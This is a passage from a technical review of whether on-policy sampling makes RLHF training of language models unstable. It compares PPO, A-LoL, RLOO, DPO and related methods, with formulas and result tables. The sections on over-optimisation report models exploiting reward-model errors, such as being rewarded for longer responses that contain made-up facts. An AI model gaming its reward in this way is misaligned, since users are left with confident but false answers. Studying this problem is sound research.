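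Offline training has its own version of the problem. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed offline training to avoid the instability of RLHF, but it acknowledges that its framework does not deal with the out-of-distribution problems that offline learning introduces. During offline training, nobody scores what the updated model would now write, so it can drift without anyone noticing. Developers who keep sampling can ask people to compare the new responses and retrain the reward model on the results, an iterative approach that *Deep Learning for Physicists* also mentions. The third mechanism explains how on-policy training can exploit a flawed reward model, but it also gives a reason to keep sampling.

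### What the cited studies tested

Many papers state in a single sentence of their introduction or related-work section that sampling or PPO is unstable, and cite earlier work. The cited studies are mostly about robots and video games, and they mostly trace instability to causes other than fresh samples.

Sun and colleagues cite two studies for the instability of on-policy training. One is by Papini, Binaghi and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, who worked on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. They do call high variance the main limitation of plain policy gradients. Their remedy takes an accurate gradient at a "snapshot" of the policy, $\tilde\theta$, from 100 trajectories (complete attempts at the task). For the next few updates, it corrects that gradient with only ten new trajectories at a time:

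$$\hat g(\theta)=\hat\nabla J(\tilde\theta)+\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big[g(\tau_i\mid\theta)-\omega_i\,g(\tau_i\mid\tilde\theta)\big].$$

Here $g(\tau_i\mid\theta)$ is the gradient estimate from one trajectory $\tau_i$ sampled from the current policy. The weight $\omega_i$ is the trajectory's probability under the snapshot divided by its probability under the current policy. The bracket estimates how much the gradient has changed since the snapshot. Both of its terms use the same trajectories, so much of their noise cancels.

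The method learned faster than an ordinary policy gradient on the pole task and did better for most of training on a swimming robot. Papini and colleagues describe it as fully on-policy and name the importance weights as an additional source of variance. Their study shows that noise is a real problem and that a method can reduce it while continuing to sample, but that correcting for a difference between policies adds some back.

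The other citation fits the claim even less well, because it describes instability in off-policy training. Anschel, Baram and Shimkin (2016), in *Averaged-DQN*, studied deep Q-learning on Atari games. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns to predict the value of each possible action and doesn't use a policy gradient. It trains on a large buffer of stored moves, and only about 1% of the buffer is new each time the network that supplies its learning targets is updated, so it learns mostly from old data. Its average score in the game Breakout still dropped suddenly from time to time, usually recovering by the next test. Anschel and colleagues attribute such drops to errors in the learned values, which feed into the targets for later values. They steadied training by averaging the last several versions of the network.

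A second line of citations leads to a paper on PPO's implementation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, write that PPO-style algorithms are unstable, use samples inefficiently and need careful tuning. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) has nearly the same sentence, and both cite only Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, for the claim.

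Engstrom and colleagues listed nine details of the standard PPO code that the original paper leaves out or barely mentions. They tested four of them: clipping the value function, scaling the rewards, initialising the networks in a special way, and lowering the learning rate over time. They trained two simulated walking robots with all 16 on/off combinations, using five seeds and a range of learning rates for each. Every detail except value clipping made a significant difference. In a further comparison, such details affected the final reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO, an older algorithm that directly limits the KL divergence of each update.

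Engstrom and colleagues also found that PPO's clipping did not keep the importance ratios within the clipping range. Since the clip has no effect on the first update on a batch, the size of that step depends on the optimiser. They suggest that this contributes to PPO's sensitivity to the learning rate. Their study is good evidence that PPO is sensitive to its settings, but it cannot show that sampling is the reason, because PPO and TRPO both learn from fresh samples.

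In their introduction, Baheti and colleagues cite work closer to language models for two separate claims. The first is that PPO is sensitive and unstable, for which they cite a paper by Yuan and colleagues that proposes a rival method, RRHF, and a survey of RLHF's problems by Casper and colleagues. The second is that new model-written batches bring a risk of mode collapse, where a model ends up with only a few kinds of response. For this they cite three other papers from 2023. One, by Shumailov and colleagues, studied models that learn by imitating the output of earlier models, which is a narrowing loop like the one above but without a reward to separate good responses from bad. Another, by Song and colleagues, is about a collapse in the reward model's scores, which happens while the reward model is being trained and does not involve samples from the policy.

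*RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes instability and a high risk of collapse to the complicated online pipeline, and proposes a reward-weighted form of fine-tuning instead. It also reports that training instability remains a problem for offline DPO, which never samples. If both kinds of method are unstable, sampling cannot be the whole explanation.

### How A-LoL trains without sampling

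*Leftover Lunch* also contains a direct experimental comparison, because Baheti and colleagues ran PPO alongside their own offline method, Advantage-Leftover Lunch (A-LoL). PPO normally treats each token as a separate action. A-LoL treats the whole response as one action, which gets one reward, so it needs no estimate of the value at each token. Multiplying and dividing the policy gradient by the reference policy's probabilities turns it into an average over responses from the reference policy:

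$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

So far this is exact, provided the reference policy can produce every response that the trained policy can. A-LoL then treats the responses in an existing dataset as if the reference policy had generated them, because that policy has learned to imitate the dataset. This is only an approximation. In the main experiment, the starting model's responses averaged a reward of 44.7, while the preferred responses in the test data averaged 50.3.

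A-LoL then replaces the reward with an advantage, $A(x,y)=R(x,y)-V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the reference policy's expected reward on prompt $x$. A small network on top of the frozen reference policy estimates $V(x)$. To train this network, Baheti and colleagues sampled one response to each of 280 validation prompts, scored the responses, and ran training for about ten minutes. The method needs no other sampling for training. The value estimate stays fixed afterwards, whereas PPO's value function must be updated as the policy changes.

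A-LoL discards every response with a negative advantage, which was about 46,000 of the 143,000 in the main experiment. Among the 50 discarded responses with the lowest advantages, 26 were unsafe, even though people had preferred them to the alternative. The method draws the remaining responses in proportion to their advantage, so that better ones come up more often, and makes the update

$$A(x,y)\;\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

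Setting $\varepsilon=0.9$ keeps the weight between 0.1 and 1.9. A-LoL's formula resembles PPO's, but its clip only caps the multiplier, so training continues to make a response above the limit more likely. In PPO, a good token stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes the upper limit.

The weights reach these limits easily because they multiply over all the tokens of a response. If each of 40 tokens becomes 2% more likely, the whole response becomes 2.2 times as likely. In practice, 66% of the weights were above the upper limit and were set to 1.9, while 23% were below the lower limit and were set to 0.1. Du and colleagues criticise the clipping because it prevents the method from reaching the true optimum of the RLHF objective. But when Baheti and colleagues removed it from A-LoL, the loss soon stopped being a valid number and the model degenerated completely. So a method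 that trains on a fixed dataset can also collapse if nothing limits its importance weights.

### PPO and A-LoL on the same conversations

The main experiment used the Helpful and Harmless data, a public collection of conversations in which people chose the better of two model-written responses. It trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model three times with each of twelve methods, using a different random seed each time. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model supplied the rewards during training, and a larger reward model scored the best checkpoint of each run on about 8,200 test conversations.

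| Method | Average reward | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.7 | 51.1 |
| Further fine-tuning on the preferred responses | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 43.3 ± 3.5 |
| PPO | 48.0 ± 0.2 | 16.9 ± 0.6 |
| A-LoL | 57.3 ± 0.3 | 42.3 ± 1.9 |
| DPO | 58.6 ± 0.8 | 66.7 ± 5.9 |

*Leftover Lunch* doesn't give the unit of length, but it is almost certainly words, because the example replies from the PPO-trained Reddit chatbot are five or six words long and the reported average is 5.8.

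PPO did badly here, but consistently. Its average reward and response length varied less between seeds than those of any other method. Baheti and colleagues plot the validation reward of each PPO run in an appendix. All three runs improved for about 2,000 steps, then improved very slowly for the remaining 4,000, and none collapsed. DPO's validation reward, by contrast, varied widely between seeds. However, three runs are too few to rank the methods by spread. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the results follow a normal distribution, a spread of 0.2 is compatible with a true standard deviation between 0.1 and 1.3, and a spread of 0.8 with one between 0.4 and 5.

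Baheti and colleagues conclude that A-LoL is more stable than PPO. Their results do not support this if instability means collapse or differences between seeds, but they do show that PPO settled on a poor policy. It learned to give short, safe answers, scoring 64.0 on the conversations that test harmlessness, almost the same as A-LoL's 64.3, but only 40 to 46 on the three sets that test helpfulness, where A-LoL scored 50 to 61. This resembles the narrowing mechanism. However, short answers are not a typical result of RLHF. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF often makes responses longer.

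The experiment also provides little evidence that noise held PPO back. Baheti and colleagues got worse results with batches of 128 responses than with 16, even though the larger batches should cut gradient noise to about a third. This is only weak evidence, because a larger batch may also mean fewer updates for the same amount of data. They attribute PPO's weakness to its need for a good starting model and a well-calibrated reward model.

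Besides not sampling, A-LoL had the advantage of training on responses from a 52-billion-parameter model, while PPO could learn only from what its own 7-billion-parameter model wrote. Simply fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised the average reward by 7.2 points, more than half of A-LoL's total gain of 12.6 and more than twice PPO's 3.3. So much of the gap between PPO and A-LoL probably comes from the quality of the training data.

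DPO had the highest average reward, but A-LoL's responses more often beat the preferred responses in the test data on helpfulness. GPT-4 judged A-LoL's response more helpful in 54% of comparisons and DPO's in 41%. Human judges agreed on the order, with 54% and 48%, but they rated DPO's responses safer more often (54% against 47%, from fewer than 50 comparisons each).

The runs that broke down outright were all offline. Besides the version without clipping, they included A-LoL KL, which replaces the importance weight with a KL penalty. A-LoL KL lost performance late in training on this data and degenerated completely on a separate commonsense-reasoning task.

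### Three comparisons that test the claim

If sampling is the root cause of instability, three comparisons should show it. Each needs a fixed definition of "unstable", because a method can be consistent across seeds and still produce a poor policy, as PPO did here.

One way to test whether sampling is enough to cause the instability is to keep the sampling and change something else, such as the baseline, the reward model, the size of the updates or the KL penalty. If the change cures the instability, sampling alone is not enough to cause it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) keeps the online samples but changes the loss to a squared error that pulls the model towards a target policy. It argues that policy gradients converge slowly and can end in poor policies, and it reports steadier control over how far the model moves from its starting point. Even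 a cure would not rule out a contribution from sampling, because noisy estimates and large steps may together do damage that neither would do alone.

Another comparison lets the samples grow older while everything else stays the same. If resampling after every update causes the instability, training should become more stable as the model resamples less often. If training becomes less stable, fresh samples were keeping it stable. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proposes a method for both kinds of data, but reports that learning can still become unstable when the data is extremely off-policy. A full test needs samples of a range of ages, because the effect may change direction between slightly old samples and very old ones.

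The last comparison removes sampling altogether, and it is the hardest to do fairly. PPO and A-LoL started from the same model and used the same reward model, but they differed in their loss, how they treated bad responses, and who had written their training data. A cleaner test would generate one fixed set of responses from the starting model, score them with the same reward model, and train that starting model on them with a loss as close as possible to the on-policy run's. If only the on-policy run collapsed, continued sampling would be a necessary part of the cause. If both runs collapsed, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as the reward model or the size of the updates.

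## Which other parts of RLHF make training unstable?

Several teams using PPO have kept sampling from the current model while changing the value function, the limits on how far the model can drift, the way one reward is spread over a response, or the reward model. Some of these changes stopped a collapse and others produced a better final model, so sampling from the current model cannot be enough on its own to cause those failures.

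### The learned value function

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether RLHF needs PPO's value function. They first varied $\lambda$. Lowering it reduces noise in the advantages but adds bias from the value function, so a low $\lambda$ should help if noise is the main problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the Helpful and Harmless conversations with $\lambda$ set to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The reward got worse with each reduction, so the noisiest setting, $\lambda = 1$, did best.

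They then removed PPO's importance ratio and its clipping, which had affected the loss less than 5% of the time. If anything, performance improved slightly. With $\lambda=1$ and no importance ratio or clipping, PPO becomes what they call a vanilla policy gradient, which still uses a value function as its baseline.

Their version of REINFORCE drops the value function too. It treats the whole response as one action and uses the average of all rewards so far in training as the baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) gets a better baseline by sampling $k$ responses to each prompt and comparing each with the others:

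$$\hat g=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R(x,y_j)\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The baseline for the last response is the average of the other three, which is 2, so its advantage is 4. The expected gradient stays correct because a response never contributes to its own baseline. Each advantage is $k/(k-1)$ times the GRPO advantage before division by the standard deviation, where $k$ is the number of responses.

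Ahmadian and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and to chat, and the Llama model to chat. GPT-4 compared the models' outputs with reference summaries or, for chat, with the responses people preferred in the data. The first three columns of figures are win rates in per cent.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Chat, Pythia | Chat, Llama | Average length, chat, Llama |
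|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, $k=4$ | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| RLOO, $k=2$ | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

REINFORCE beat PPO by between 3 and 23 points and required loading one fewer network. RLOO did even better but took extra sampling time. In these experiments, taking more samples was the best way to deal with noisy gradients.

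PPO's short replies probably come more from its value function or its settings than from training on the model's own output, which bears on the narrowing mechanism. In the *Leftover Lunch* experiment, PPO also produced very short replies on the same conversations with a LLaMA model of the same size. Vanilla policy gradient and REINFORCE also trained the model on its own responses, but they produced replies more than twice as long as PPO's.

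PPO's deficit may be a different size in a better-tuned run. The win rates also don't measure collapse, because they come from each run's best checkpoint, and the table doesn't report the spread between seeds.

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the success of the simpler methods to the model's starting point. Earlier studies in which REINFORCE failed on language tasks started from random or weakly trained models. A random model almost never writes a readable answer, so its samples contain little to learn from. The fine-tuned Llama model, after the first token of a response, put about 60% of the probability on the most likely next token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

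These figures alone don't establish that the gradient has little noise. Even if the most likely token always had a probability of 60%, a 60-token response made up entirely of such tokens would have a chance of only about 5 in 100 trillion, so whole responses can vary enormously. The experiment with $\lambda$ is more direct evidence. Zheng and colleagues also found that starting PPO without supervised fine-tuning severely damaged the model's language ability.

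Keeping the value function but training it before the first policy update made training steadier. Whether the value function started as a copy of the reward model or of the fine-tuned language model made little difference in the end. This suggests that much of the early instability comes from a value function that cannot yet predict rewards.

### Limits on drift and other settings

Zheng and colleagues studied collapse more directly by training a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with ordinary PPO and a learned reward model. The reward rose and the training losses converged smoothly, but human and GPT-4 judgements didn't improve to match. The model had settled into fixed patterns that the reward model overrated, which they call "pattern collapse". Its responses grew longer, its perplexity fell, and its KL divergence from the starting model changed markedly. They then tested a series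 of changes to prevent this collapse.

| Change | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | Little difference |
| Normalising and clipping rewards | Steadier for a while, but with signs that collapse would come later |
| Normalising and clipping advantages | Similar, but harder to tune |
| Adding a KL penalty at each token | Lasting stability |
| Rewarding varied output with an entropy bonus | Lasting stability with the right settings, but very sensitive to them |
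| Training the value function first | Steadier, especially early on |

With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, response quality improved substantially while the policy stayed very close to its starting point. According to Zheng and colleagues, Anthropic had earlier used 0.001 and found no significant effect, so researchers can easily miss the benefit if they set the penalty too low.

Their final recipe, PPO-max, combines the KL penalty, normalised and clipped rewards, and a pre-trained value function with several smaller changes, including limits on gradient size and a small buffer of past samples. Training ran stably for 10,000 steps, with sampling continuing throughout. In human comparisons on English prompts that test harmlessness, evaluators preferred the trained model's responses 62% of the time and the starting model's 5%. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%.

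Zheng and colleagues also tried using the reference model as the old policy in PPO's importance ratio throughout training, which they describe as equivalent to an infinitely large buffer of old samples. They expected severe damage but saw only some fluctuation late in training. Combining this change with the KL penalty made training even steadier but produced a worse final policy, so a run can be stable because the model learns less.

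A badly controlled KL penalty can cause trouble of its own. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* compares PPO with its own method, APA, on the Helpful and Harmless data. Both sampled 64 responses at a time and made two passes over them. This version of PPO adjusts its penalty automatically according to how far the policy has drifted. APA instead minimises

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}-\frac{A_t}{\beta}\Big)^2,$$

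which gives every token a target. With $\beta=0.1$, a token with an advantage of 0.1 should become $e\approx 2.7$ times as likely as under the reference policy. If it becomes more likely than that, the loss pushes it back.

With models of 125 million and 1 billion parameters, PPO's reward began to fall after some steps, while APA remained stable. PPO was steadier with larger models. The paper attributes the drops in reward to PPO's KL controller. Without the KL penalty, PPO learned about as efficiently as APA, but it drifted further from the initial model for the same gain in reward. Both methods sampled from the current model, so the difference in stability must come from how they used the samples.

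Software can cause trouble as well, because the sampling and training programs may assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

### One reward for a whole response

*S2T-RLHF* argues that giving each response a single reward is a structural problem that better implementation cannot fix. When hundreds of tokens share one reward, most of them get advantages of the same sign, and the size of the update tends to grow with the length of the response.

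The proposed remedy divides the reward among sentences first and then among tokens. To estimate a sentence's influence, the software deletes one word at a time, in up to three variants, and sends each edited response back to the reward model. A formula borrowed from bargaining theory turns these influences into shares of the reward, and a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens. If $w_t$ is the share of token $t$, $\bar w$ is the average share and $A$ is the response's advantage, the token's advantage becomes

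$$A_t=A\,\big[(1-\mu)+\mu\,\text{clip}(w_t/\bar w)\big].$$

With $\mu=0$, every token gets the same advantage. The clip prevents any single token from dominating the update.

The main experiment trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with PPO on the Helpful and Harmless data, using a 2-billion-parameter reward model and three seeds. The table compares ordinary PPO with the full method.

| Measure | Steps | Ordinary PPO | S2T-RLHF |
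|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the PPO objective between checkpoints | 0–1,000 | 0.0113 ± 0.0337 | 0.0010 ± 0.0130 |
| Change in the PPO objective between checkpoints | 5,000–6,000 | 0.0111 ± 0.0256 | 0.0072 ± 0.0136 |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | 5,000–6,000 | 0.0052 ± 0.0014 | 0.0084 ± 0.0029 |
| Variance of reward scores in a batch | 5,000–6,000 | 0.24 ± 0.33 | 0.45 ± 0.42 |

With S2T-RLHF, the objective fluctuated less on average, but the spreads are larger than the averages, so three seeds give only weak evidence of an improvement. The other two measures were higher late in training. The evidence that S2T-RLHF produces better responses is stronger. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model rated its responses better in 51.1% of comparisons and ordinary PPO's better in 39.5%. In tests with two smaller models, S2T-RLHF won by 58% to 28% and by 57% to 30%, with GPT-4o-mini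 as the judge.

Dividing the reward too finely caused the clearest failures. ABC and SCAR divide it directly among tokens, and at about three times the usual learning rate their reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. S2T-RLHF's did not. In separate tests at the same learning rate, ordinary PPO with one reward per response was among the methods that drifted least from the reference policy. Giving only one reward per response may slow learning, but these tests do not show that it causes collapse.

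Ahmadian and colleagues got good results with the opposite approach, treating the response as a single unit. The two findings are compatible because either giving each token more specific feedback or averaging over more responses can reduce noise. RLOO needs more samples, while S2T-RLHF needs more scoring. A training step took 21.2 seconds with S2T-RLHF, including 8.8 seconds to estimate the sentences' influence, compared with 11.7 seconds with ordinary PPO.

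### Uneven reward scales

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so its training determines only the differences between their scores. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would leave the training loss unchanged. The average score can therefore differ arbitrarily between kinds of task.

Suppose coding answers earn an average reward of 3, factual answers earn an average of 1, and the algorithm subtracts a common baseline of 2. An average coding answer then gets an advantage of +1 and an average factual answer gets −1, although both are typical answers of their kind. With fresh samples, these offsets cancel in expectation, but they still add noise to the gradient. A separate baseline for each prompt, as in RLOO, removes them.

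Peng, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing RLHF Through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, found such differences across the 61 kinds of task in their preference data. They suggest that the differences could lead a model to carry the style of high-scoring coding answers over to other questions. Their Advantage Model predicts how much better a response is than the expected response to its prompt. Writing $a(x,y)$ for its score, they minimise

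$$-\log\sigma\big(a(x,y_w)-a(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(m-a(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(m+a(x,y_l)\big),$$

with $m=2.5$. The first term is the usual comparison loss. The other two discourage scores far above $m$ for preferred responses and far below $-m$ for rejected ones.

They added a second technique, Selective Rehearsal, to stop the model forgetting skills it had learned during fine-tuning. It groups the training prompts by meaning and keeps the starting model's highest-scoring responses in each group. During PPO, the policy also trains to imitate these responses, with a small weight of 0.01.

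Peng and colleagues used PPO to train a 176-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model for 100 steps. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's responses with the starting model's, on general prompts and on 1,704 examples that tested earlier skills. Each cell gives the PPO-trained model's win and loss percentages.

| Training | General prompts | Earlier skills |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with an ordinary reward model | 12.7 / 12.6 | 16.9 / 29.3 |
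| PPO with the Advantage Model | 14.9 / 10.4 | 9.7 / 8.4 |
| The same with Selective Rehearsal | 15.8 / 9.8 | 10.3 / 8.0 |

Changing only the reward model removed most of the losses on earlier skills, but it also removed many of the wins. Ties rose from 54% to 82%, so part of the benefit may come from changing the model less. The two reward models predicted which response people preferred almost equally well (74.8% and 75.3% accuracy on Peng and colleagues' own data), so the difference did not show up in their accuracy. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues' reward model was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass over the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results with the 200-step version.

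### Does sampling cause over-optimisation?

Better scaling doesn't help if the reward model gives the wrong responses higher scores. Zheng and colleagues looked at test pairs where their Chinese reward model's scores differed most from human preferences, and found that it scored notably longer responses higher, many of which contained made-up facts.

Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even with best-of-$n$, where the policy never changes. The relationship between the proxy score and the true score (from the model standing in for human judges) was similar for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning. If the feedback loop between the policy and its samples were the main cause of over-optimisation, reinforcement learning should have had a lower true score than best-of-$n$ at the same proxy score. Reinforcement learning did need a larger KL divergence, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise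 it.

Selection alone can do the damage. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a worthless quirk that the reward model scores above everything else. Best-of-10 picks a response with the quirk for about 1% of prompts, best-of-100 for about 10%, and best-of-1,000 for about 63%. As the number of samples grows, selection goes from mostly finding better responses to mostly finding the quirk, even though the model never changes.

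Updating the policy can still make matters worse, because repeated sampling and updating can reach errors in the reward model that selection from the starting model would almost never find. If the quirk appeared in one response in 10 million, best-of-1,000 would find it for only one prompt in 10,000. A policy that learns from its samples could learn the quirk in stages, if milder versions also earned extra reward and each made the next more likely.

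More preference data should delay the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* treats the KL divergence at which true reward peaks as a function of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. A larger policy did not delay the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where policies of different sizes peaked at a similar divergence and had similar gaps between proxy and true scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits results from DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model.

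### What the case against sampling can still claim

On-policy sampling may still make other faults more damaging. The success of the KL penalty is compatible with this, because the penalty slows any feedback loop as well as keeping responses within the range that the reward model can score accurately. Zheng and colleagues' results cannot separate these two effects. The experiments with $\lambda$ and with APA are more informative here, because they changed how the algorithm estimated or used advantages.

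The evidence on gradient noise also comes from a favourable setting. Ahmadian and colleagues trained capable models to write short responses, and their reward models gave every response a graded score. Noise could matter much more on hard mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, where nearly all samples may fail.

These runs were not strictly on-policy either. Ahmadian and colleagues made two updates per batch, and Zheng and colleagues split each batch of 128 responses into minibatches of 32. Their results show that training can be stable on nearly fresh samples. But neither team varied the age of the samples while keeping everything else the same, so we don't know whether fresher or older samples would have been better.

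## What happens as the samples grow older than the model?

Experiments that change only the staleness of the samples mostly find that training becomes less stable as the samples age, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fresh samples made RLHF unstable. Slightly old samples do little harm, but much older ones either slow learning or make the run collapse. Collapse is worse because the run loses what it learned, while a slow run may still catch up with more updates.

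### Why the exact correction is noisy

The exact correction for an old response is its importance ratio, which is the product of the ratios of all its tokens:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t.$$

If recent updates have made every token in a response 2% more likely, the ratio is $1.02^{200}\approx 52$ for a response of 200 tokens. For 1,000 tokens it is about 400 million, and that response would far outweigh the rest of its batch.

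Real changes go in both directions and partly cancel, but the noise still grows exponentially with length. Suppose each token's ratio is either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The whole response's ratio then averages 1, but its standard deviation is 2.5 for 200 tokens and about 145 for 1,000. A typical 1,000-token response has a ratio of about 0.007. The average stays at 1 only because a few rare responses have enormous ratios, and many batches of 512 responses would contain none. The corrected gradient is therefore right on average but nearly useless for any single update.

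### What token-level ratios leave out

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by multiplying each token's gradient by that token's ratio alone. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, explain when this shortcut is justified. Write each token's ratio as $1+\delta_t$. If the $\delta_t$ are small enough, products such as $\delta_1\delta_2$ are negligible, and

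$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t.$$

A token-level method uses the gradient of the right-hand side, which is the sum of the gradients of the token ratios. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the true objective.

The approximation depends on the total change over a response, so a small change per token isn't enough. If each of 200 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the exact ratio is 1.22 and the approximation gives 1.20. At 2% per token, the exact ratio is 52 and the approximation gives 5. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, prove a limit on the resulting error. For one response with advantage $A$, the token-level gradient differs from the exact one by at most

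$$|A|\,(e^{D}-1)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big\|,\qquad D=\sum_{t=1}^{T}|\log\rho_t|.$$

This is a worst case, because $D$ adds up changes in opposite directions rather than cancelling them. But the factor $e^D-1$ rises from 0.22 in the first example to 51 in the second, so the guarantee weakens quickly.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues also split each token's ratio into two factors:

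$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{training-inference mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is a token's probability in the sampling software, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is its probability in the training software under the same weights. If the sampling software assigns a token 50%, the training software assigns it 51%, and later updates raise that to 56.1%, the factors are 51/50 = 1.02 and 56.1/51 = 1.10, and their product is 1.122. The approximation requires both factors to stay close to 1, but only the second depends on the sample's age.

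Token-level ratios therefore replace most of the noise with bias, because they ignore changes in the probability of the rest of the response. Clipping adds further bias by removing tokens whose probabilities have moved too far. When samples are only slightly stale, using token ratios, clipped or not, makes only a modest difference. Li, Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with verifiable rewards, making four updates per round of sampling. Average accuracy was 47.3% with no ratios, 48.1% with unclipped token ratios and 49.1% with clipped ones.

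At higher staleness, the clipping range becomes harder to set. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that widening the range from the usual 0.8–1.2 to 0–5 kept most tokens in the gradient and restored fast early learning, so the old samples still contained useful information. But the wider range also let in harmful updates, and the paper traces collapse to tokens in low-scoring responses that the current model already gives a much lower probability than the old one did. With the usual range, training stops lowering such a token's probability once the ratio of the current probability to the old one falls below 0.8, but with a lower limit of 0 it continues.

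### Staleness with a learned reward model

Noukhovitch and colleagues ran the most direct test on RLHF itself, training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Like Gao and colleagues in their over-optimisation experiment, they used a large reward model (here with 6.7 billion parameters) in place of human judges, and trained a smaller one on its preference labels to supply the rewards. They measured success by how often the large model scored the trained policy's summaries higher than human-written ones.

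Every run made 256 updates, each on 512 summaries of up to 128 tokens. The experiment varied $N$, the number of mini-batches that the policy generated before training on them one after another. With $N=1$, every sample comes from the current policy. With $N=64$, the last mini-batch of each round is 63 updates old when the policy trains on it, and the policy generates samples only four times per run.

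With a 410-million-parameter policy, PPO did best at $N=1$ and almost as well at $N=2$, then got steadily worse as $N$ increased. Noukhovitch and colleagues also plotted the win rate against drift from the starting model, measured by how unlikely the new summaries were under that model. All the PPO runs followed roughly the same curve, but those with staler samples had moved less far along it after the same number of updates. Stale samples therefore slowed learning without causing collapse or worsening the trade-off between quality and drift. Since all the runs had the same length, the experiment can't show whether the slower ones would have caught up.

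The choice of loss mattered more as the samples aged. PPO was the best method with fresh samples, but both PPO and RLOO lost much of their performance at higher $N$. Online DPO was the most robust, and the only method that still learned reasonably well at $N=64$. One possible reason was that it used two summaries per prompt, while the other methods used one. To test this, Noukhovitch and colleagues sampled two summaries and trained the model to imitate the better one. That method was not robust to older samples either, so they suggest that Online DPO is robust because its loss contrasts a better response with a worse one.

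The RLOO runs in this comparison used PPO's clipped importance ratio, which ordinary RLOO lacks. An appendix shows what happens without it. The alternative loss, for a response with advantage $A$, was

$$A\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The $\log\pi_{\text{old}}$ term is constant, so it disappears from the gradient and the update is the same as with no correction for the old model. Training on old samples as if they were fresh caused the clearest collapse in the study. At $N=16$, performance fell to zero, although the starting model won about 25% of comparisons. The version with a clipped ratio remained robust.

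Larger policies were more robust to old samples. With online DPO, the 410-million-parameter policy ended far from the best trade-off at $N=16$ and $N=32$, while the 2.8-billion-parameter policy stayed close to it even at $N=64$. A larger reward model reduced over-optimisation but didn't make training more robust to old samples.

Because samples one update old did little harm, Noukhovitch and colleagues could run generation and training at the same time on different GPUs. They compared this asynchronous training with synchronous training on fresh samples, using online DPO for all three tasks.

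| Task and reward | Model | Result, fresh samples | Result, one update old | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, reward model | Pythia 2.8B | Similar win rate and drift | Similar win rate and drift | About 25% |
| Chatbot, reward model | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% win rate | 57.2% win rate | About 40% |
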